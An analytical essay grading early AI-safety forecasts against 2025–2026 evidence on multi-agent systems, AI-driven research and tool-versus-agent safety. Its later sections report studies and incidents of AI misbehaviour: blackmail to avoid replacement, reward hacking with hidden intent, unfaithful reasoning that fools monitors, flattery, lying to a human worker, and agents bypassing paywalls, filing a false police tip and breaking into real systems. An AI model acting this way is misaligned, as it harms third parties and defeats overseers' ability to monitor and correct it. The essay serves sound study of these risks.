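Even if one model can do every job, several copies might do a large job better than one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* compares groups of agents to human societies, which achieve much more than individuals because they coordinate. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes how the system's lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and starts several sub-agents that search at the same time. The lead agent then combines what they find.

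The lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the sub-agents were Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model. On Anthropic's own research test, this combination did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. The advantage was largest for questions with many independent parts, such as finding all the board members of each company on a long list.

That result supports Drexler less than it seems to, because the agents had different jobs but were all general models. The lead agent also resembles a system Ngo had warned about. He thought a system for combining services would itself need a broad understanding of the world, and could be dangerous if it had goals of its own. In his 2023 review, Drexler similarly expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. He was more optimistic than Ngo because he thought people could monitor and correct these services more easily than a single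 agent.

Part of the gain may also come from extra computing, since several agents can read far more pages than one. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving teams and single agents the same tasks, programs and limit on total steps. A single agent could therefore take more steps than any one member of a team.

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six sets of tasks, which made 260 combinations. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

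- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its members can also talk to each other.

The table shows how often one agent succeeded, and how much higher or lower the teams' success rates were relative to that:

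| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied enormously between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at the business itself. Their findings were useful without constant discussion. A single agent had to do this work in sequence and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

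A Minecraft task is the opposite case. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a useful job. The team spent the rest of its effort on messages.

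Checking answers also mattered. Teams of independent agents, which never compared their answers, did the worst of any kind of team on five of the six sets of tasks. They did best on the command-line tasks, but only slightly better than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues then estimated when a larger team helps. Simplified, the part of their formula that depends on team size is:

`benefit of more agents = (0.040 − 0.236 × S) × log(1 + number of agents)`

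Here S is how well one agent does alone, relative to the average. The benefit of coordination falls to zero when S is 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, a single agent already does well enough that coordination hurts more than it helps.

The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the estimate of 0.040 was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Decentralised teams still helped on the office tasks, even though those were above the threshold. The software and command-line results came from only 20 tasks per combination, so a 2% difference could easily be due to chance.

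*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and coordination took up more of the work in larger teams. Token use doesn't show which team built the best application.

Ngo correctly forecast that many tasks would not split cleanly. Every team arrangement did worse than a single agent at planning and at fixing software, even though the agents were fluent enough to explain everything to one another. The financial results, however, do support dividing work. Companies may also use teams just to finish sooner, but Kim and colleagues did not measure speed. They tested teams of at most four agents and used no models released after 2025. Stronger models need less help on short tasks, but they can also take on projects large enough to have many separate parts.

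### AI that improves AI

Drexler expected AI to speed up its own development through ordinary research. AI services would find better training methods, which would produce better services that could do more of the research. In the older picture, one agent improved itself. In a 2017 comment, Yudkowsky imagined a research AI whose parts modified themselves during training, while its developers kept patching the misbehaviour they noticed. Kokotajlo later called this comment prophetic compared with Drexler's report. Barnett thought AIs would more likely assist human researchers, who would gradually become unnecessary.

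Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is one attempt to measure how much of the company's model-development work AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, the AI does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise, while at level 5 it needs no human involvement.

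In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. None of the work reached level 5. Claude rated the work it had contributed to, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The share of work it led may also differ from its share of the progress.

METR examined the effect on progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see. A small team spent 11 weeks on the investigation and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of that speedup to AI.

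The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence could help competitors. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration.

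Drexler's claim about research held. AI now does a large share of the research at a leading company, and improvements still go through ordinary development, where agents write code and run experiments and a new training run produces the next model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes full self-improvement as one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future. If "automate" means the whole process, the grade is "undecided".

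Drexler was less accurate about which systems would do the research. He described diverse, specialised AI tools, but at Anthropic a general model does much of the work of developing its successor. No model rewrites its own network while running, but current practice is closer to that than his report suggests. If Claude had a harmful goal, it could in principle pass it on through the training data or code it wrote for its successor. Drexler's distinction between an AI rewriting itself and AI tools developing new systems would then offer little protection unless people or other systems caught the problem.

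### Were people pushed out of the loop?

In 2019, a commenter on Ngo's post responded to his forecast about people by predicting that chief executives would keep their jobs and use AI advisers much as drivers use Google Maps. They would nearly always follow the advice, but would check it for problems, as a driver watches for closed roads. Ngo replied that this hardly counted as being in the loop. The AI would be doing the chief executive's job, and the person would be more like a board of directors, ready to press a stop button.

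Most programmers have not reached that point. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude with each instruction.

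People may find it harder to remain the ones who decide what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, so if AI made them better than people do, there would be much less reason to ask a person.

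Even the supervision is partly automatic. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that software blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they took effect. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. People could never read everything that so many agents do, so they rely on software to select what they see.

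Ngo's forecast partly held. People no longer take part in many individual steps, and in about a quarter of Anthropic's research their only role is to supervise. People still choose most of the goals, and no major company has replaced its chief executive with an AI. Mowshowitz cites extrapolations in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens, Ngo's forecast will have held for at least one important kind of work.

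### Learning and use

Drexler thought many discussions of superintelligence confused the ability to learn with the ability to do things. A person learns by working, but a developer can stop training an AI before anyone uses it, and the AI can still be extremely good at its job without learning anything more. This matters for safety because people then use the same system that was tested.

Language models fit this well in one respect, because developers change the network during training and normally leave it unchanged while it is in use. In his 2023 review, Drexler added that the models had learned an enormous amount from text without taking any actions.

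Agents blur the separation. The description of an agent in Kim and colleagues' paper shows how:

`action = π(history)`

`new history = history + action + result`

Here π is the rule that chooses each action, in practice the trained model. The model's network stays the same throughout a task, but the agent can still learn because the history grows after every step. If it tries a command and gets an error message, the message becomes part of the history and the agent can choose a different command.

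Ordinarily that learning disappears when the task ends, but an agent that saves notes can read them next time, and so can other agents. Shah pointed out in his 2019 summary that an agent with an external memory might learn or plan in ways that its original training did not cover, so freezing the network would not remove the concern.

Training has also moved closer to use, because models now practise whole tasks during reinforcement learning. The claim that learning would stay separate from use partly held. The network still doesn't learn during ordinary use, but some of the other things that determine how an agent behaves do change. Someone could fairly judge that the claim held, on the grounds that Drexler's main point was that developers *can* separate learning from use.

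### Could people prevent collusion?

If one AI checks another's work, the two might cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. Drexler thought people could prevent this fairly easily by using systems with different abilities, knowledge and roles, and having some propose plans while others compete to find flaws. The critics would keep no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not trade favours with the proposers over time.

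A group of critics is more reliable when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three critics each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases, but if they are copies with the same blind spots, all three miss it once in ten. Because economics led developers to a few general models, critics with different blind spots are harder to find.

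Copies of a model can still be useful as critics. A participant in the 2023 discussion had noticed that when a user tricked GPT-4 into breaking its rules, a fresh session that had not seen the trick could often recognise the forbidden output. Drexler similarly argued in his review that developers can give copies of the same model different training and instructions, and don't have to let them communicate or retain memories.

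METR investigated a real hacking incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents collaborated. The incident is a warning, but it didn't test Drexler's precautions, which he proposed for oracles that compete as planners and critics. His claim is undecided because nobody has tried the full set of precautions on systems as capable as the ones he had in mind. The word "readily" may prove too optimistic, since the precautions work only if people can control what the systems share and remember.

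### Grading claim 9

Claim 9 partly held. As Drexler expected, companies sell AI mostly as help with limited tasks, and agents are one product among others. A business may use AI to answer customers, write code and check invoices without giving one system control of the whole business. But most of these services run on a few general models, and Drexler had expected the underlying models to be much more varied.

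A grader could reasonably mark Drexler's prediction as "held", since he defines a service by what a system does, not by how developers build it. By that definition, a general model with a narrow job counts as a service. The stronger claim that Gwern attributed to him, that narrow tools would win economically, failed. Narrow tools are still the best choice for some scientific work, but general models have taken over most of the paid work with text and code.

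Ngo's larger forecast is still unresolved. He thought the first AI far beyond human ability would most likely be an agent with open-ended goals, and that such agents would eventually overtake any collection of services. The general agents of 2026 make the first part look more plausible than it did in 2019, because developers no longer have to join hundreds of narrow systems to get broad ability. But it isn't clear from these agents whether open-ended goals make an agent more capable. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a model a series of limited tasks and another copy one broad goal, with the same computing power, and comparing their results over several months.

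## Were tools safer, and do today's agents have goals of their own?

Claim 10 is Karnofsky's view that an AGI running as a tool would be far safer than one running as an agent. It depends on a narrower claim in the same 2012 post, that there is "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" when a tool displays its results. The people he was arguing with assumed that an advanced agent would have a lasting goal and would pursue it regardless of what its users wanted.

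These are the hardest claims in the debate to grade. To show that a system tricked someone, a grader has to know why it produced an answer, which the answer alone doesn't reveal. To test whether people can check superhuman work, researchers need problems that are too hard for people but have known solutions. Researchers have to infer a neural network's goal from its behaviour, usually in made-up scenarios, because the goal isn't written anywhere in the network. Safety is hard to compare because there is no record of the accidents that would have happened if someone had let a tool act, or had limited an agent to giving advice.

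### Does a tool have a reason to mislead?

Karnofsky thought that a program told only to calculate the best action and summarise the calculation would have no motive to deceive. He accepted that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. But he expected people to see how it had reached its answer, and even to use it to test a goal before giving that goal to an agent. Tallinn was less sure, and in Karnofsky and Tallinn he listed "giving manipulative answers" among the side effects that a safe tool must not have.

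Yudkowsky had objected that such a program needs a rule for choosing among possible summaries. He thought a more formal version of the instruction to summarise would tell the program to bring the user's beliefs closer to reality. Write r for a possible report and B(r) for what the reader believes after reading it:

`informative report = argmax over r of accuracy(B(r))`

`pleasing report = argmax over r of approval(B(r))`

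Both lines have the same form as the line that picks the best action, and both select words based on their effect on a person. The second obviously favours flattery. The first can also go wrong, because a report can make itself true, as when a forecast of a bank panic starts one.

Karnofsky could answer that his program does neither of these things and instead prints a fixed summary, as Google Maps draws a route on a map. This works for routes, but there is no obvious way to display a plan with thousands of steps.

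### The flattering ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

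A small change in a reward can have this effect. Suppose training scores each answer like this, where w is the weight on approval:

`reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval`

Suppose an honest answer has a quality of 0.9 and an approval of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on approval, is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.78 and the flattering one 0.69, but if w is 0.5, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75. The flattering answer scores higher once w passes about 0.43, and the developers may not notice when it does.

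The flattering model misled people just by talking, so keeping a person in charge of every action did not protect them. But nothing suggests that it planned to mislead anyone, and the word "intentional" matters in Karnofsky's claim. He had also described a tool without goals, whereas OpenAI had trained its model to give answers that scored well with readers. ChatGPT was mostly a tool in those conversations, judged by what it could do to the world, but it was not trained in the way he had in mind.

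A test of GPT-4 before its release is a clearer case of deliberate deception by text alone. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the test. The model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. It reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 was working as an agent, since the testers had given it a task to carry out. A tool that only answers its own user has fewer occasions for that kind of lie.

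### Do explanations give the real reasons?

A person reviewing a tool's plan needs to know what produced it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the transparency Karnofsky wanted. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether that reasoning could be trusted:

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
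2. They asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" reports that when models used a hint to answer a question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six environments, each with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

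These questions were easy enough that a model could answer them without writing anything down. On a harder problem, it may need to write out its steps to reach an answer, which would leave less room for a hidden cause. Leaving out a reason is not the same as lying, but either way the reader gets a wrong account of the decision.

A more serious example comes from agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had first said the models seemed to believe these systems were simulated, because their reasoning stated this. It now thinks it should not have made such a strong claim on that basis.

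The worst incident involved a model called Mythos 5. Researchers replayed the transcript from different points and edited it to make it clearer that the systems under attack were real. The model then acknowledged a greater risk of harm in its reasoning, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A monitoring program that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

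A person who reads a tool's plan relies on its explanation, just as that monitoring program did. This supports Yudkowsky's view that getting a truthful explanation is a separate engineering problem, which developers do not solve simply by telling a program to explain itself.

### Can people check the answers?

Even an honest report may be too complicated to check. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the chess computer. If it recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no one can confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted.

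But people can often check a result without following the reasoning. A laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape. A computer can verify a proof line by line, as one did for the main theorems in DeepMind's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. This works when a test is quick and a failed test does little damage. It doesn't help a government judge whether a 20-year economic plan is sound.

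Recent experiments found a more ordinary problem: people accept wrong answers they could have caught. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short puzzles designed to tempt them into a wrong first answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

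If people reviewed a tool's harmful plans that carelessly, they would stop only a fifth of them. Puzzles have low stakes, and most people would think harder before acting on a plan that could ruin them. Professional training is not a complete defence, though. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave written cases to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who saw AI advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%, while those who saw advice without the errors scored 85%.

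Both experiments show that having a person approve each step provides less safety than Karnofsky's definition of a tool suggests, even when the work is well within that person's abilities. Neither experiment tested superhuman answers.

### What would count as a lasting goal?

Codex has a goal in a weak sense. When a user asks for a diagram, Codex runs in a loop until the diagram is in the file. The Singularity Institute had in mind a much stronger kind of goal, a utility function that stays the same across tasks.

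Karnofsky pointed out that a person could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, or to any other set of actions, so finding one that fits proves little. Better evidence would be an aim that nobody assigned, that appears across unrelated tasks, and that the system pursues even when this makes it worse at its assigned task. An aim that vanishes when the user rewrites the prompt probably comes from the prompt, or from a character the model is playing, as the simulators account would predict.

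### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known experiment on agents' goals is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic. It put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The model's instructions gave it a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, while GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

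Some models also attempted blackmail when their goal matched the firm's and the threat of replacement was the only pressure. This is closer to having a goal of their own, since nobody had told them to stay in operation. They did not attempt blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

The setting was very artificial. The researchers put the affair and the replacement in a handful of emails and closed off most other ways to respond, which made blackmail an obvious next step in the story. A model trained to continue text might have just been finishing that story. The researchers tried to check this by having Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that this was a test. The difference seems to be evidence against play-acting,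 but after the Mythos 5 incident it is hard to rely much on what a model writes about whether its surroundings are real.

According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says its newer models no longer show it. If Anthropic is right, the models had learned a role from earlier writing about AI, perhaps including this debate, and more training could replace it.

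Models may pass the original test only because they have learned what it looks like. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described new scenarios in which an agent worked against its user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. The failures included altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human to act for the agent.

Another experiment suggests how ordinary training might produce something like a goal. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper about an experimental Anthropic model that was trained on real programming tasks used in developing Claude and learned to cheat on them. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. It reportedly hid its intent 70% of the time. This is the best evidence that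 a habit from one kind of task can spread to others, as a lasting goal would. But the researchers had first given the model information about how to cheat, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

### Steady preferences, scattered mistakes

Two other studies measured consistency, and at first they seem to disagree. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as winning some money or saving an animal's life. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and an uncertainty σ:

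`P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))`

Φ is the standard curve that turns a difference into a probability. If x is ahead by 1 and both uncertainties are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

Given any three outcomes, a model that answered at random would choose in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time. The largest models almost never did this, and generally the more capable a model was, the better a single set of utilities fitted its choices. Some of the values were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it valued lives in some countries many times more than lives in others.

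So the fit is more informative than Karnofsky's remark about Google Maps might suggest, because the answers could have failed to fit. But the models had to choose, so even a model with no preference would pick an option, and a slight bias from the wording can then look like a firm preference. Giving consistent answers to a survey is also very different from working toward the preferred outcome for a week.

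*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looked at how models fail. The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into a part that was the same each time and a part that varied:

`error = bias² + variance`

`incoherence = variance / error`

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that answers 3 every time has an error of 9 and an incoherence of 0. One that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has an error of 9, but its incoherence is 1. A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal should resemble the first model.

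The researchers found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, in every task and leading model they measured. Model size had a mixed effect, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise even while both kinds of error shrink, if the consistent errors shrink faster. Varied actions can also serve one aim, as when a burglar tries a different window every night. Most of the tasks had known right answers and gave the models little to gain by pursuing some other goal.

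The two studies are compatible, because a model can give stable answers about what it prefers and still lose track of a long task. To be the kind of agent the Singularity Institute feared, a model would need both stable preferences and the ability to act on them for a long time. No experiment has yet shown the two together in a leading model.

### What agents did on real websites

Behaviour outside invented scenarios is better evidence, but there is less of it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in its own web-fetching program. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

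On 18 July 2026, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police web page about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including this one. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

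In another case, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude obtained total vote counts normally sold for a fee. Claude did not access or change any voter's registration.

A lasting goal is hard to see in any of these cases. Haiku was not pursuing the murder as a goal, and would presumably have filled in a form on an unrelated subject in the same way. Anthropic calls most of the cases "persistence", which Fortune explains as when a task cannot be done as given and the model works around a restriction instead of stopping.

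The more serious incidents fit the same description. In its four cybersecurity cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight, and it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. One of the models involved stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation suggests they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

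An agent that does harm to complete a task or get a better score is still dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, and persistence is roughly what that would look like early on. But the trend is not simple. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, though the newer models may also have been more aware that they were in a simulation.

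Nobody outside the companies can tell how common such behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts Anthropic reviewed, and that the company was investigating its own product. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, judged the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". That report covered the models of summer 2025, before any of these incidents.

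### Would a tool have avoided the harm?

Claim 10 compares two ways of running the same system, so judging it fairly means asking what would have happened if a person had carried out each step.

| Harm | Would a tool have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| False police tip | Almost certainly, since few people would submit an invented sighting |
| Vote counts taken without payment | Probably, if the person knew that the state charged for them |
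| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Probably, but the person might also have thought the target was simulated |
| Flattery by ChatGPT | No |
| Explanations that omit the real cause | No |

The third row is less certain than it looks. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, while the people running the tests thought it was closed. A tester who approved each command would have started with the same false belief that the model's instructions contained. But over a run of ten hours or more, an attentive person would probably have noticed the signs that Mythos 5 explained away.

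Acting through a person would therefore have prevented most of the harms that agents caused, but also most of the work they did. No one would go through thousands of steps to test a model on random web pages. The comparison also depends on how safe the person is. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a driver with a navigation app, Karnofsky's original example, is probably more dangerous than a Waymo car.

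### Grades

| Claim | Grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool has no reason to trick its user (Karnofsky) | Undecided | Tests of a leading general model that nobody had rewarded for readers' reactions |
| Explaining a plan is itself an optimisation problem (Yudkowsky) | Held | Explanations that prove reliable without any training or testing for it |
| People cannot check superhuman answers (Yudkowsky) | Partly held | A trial in which people catch nearly all planted errors in work beyond their own ability |
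| Advanced agents maximise a lasting goal (the Singularity Institute) | Undecided | One unassigned aim that appears across unrelated jobs and makes the agent worse at them |
| Tools are far safer than agents (claim 10) | Partly held | Counts of harm from the same model doing the same work as an adviser and as an agent |

The trickery claim is undecided because its condition was not met. AlphaFold and GraphCast don't manipulate anyone, but their output also isn't meant to please a reader. Scientist AI might eventually test the claim properly. A grader who judges by what people actually bought could choose "failed", since the most popular system that mainly talked was one OpenAI had to withdraw for flattering its users.

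Evidence from real use points against the institute's claim about lasting goals, and someone grading only the agents on sale in 2026 could reasonably mark it "failed". But the institute was writing about machines vastly more intelligent than people, and a system with a hidden goal might behave much like an obedient one until it was capable enough to achieve it. If agents keep getting more capable, work for months at a time and still show only the aims in their instructions, the grade should move toward "failed", even though hidden goals would remain possible.

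Someone concerned mainly with accidents could fairly rate claim 10 as "held", because a person would have stopped most of the recorded accidents. "Far more safe" is harder to defend for a system that can persuade its user to take the wrong action.
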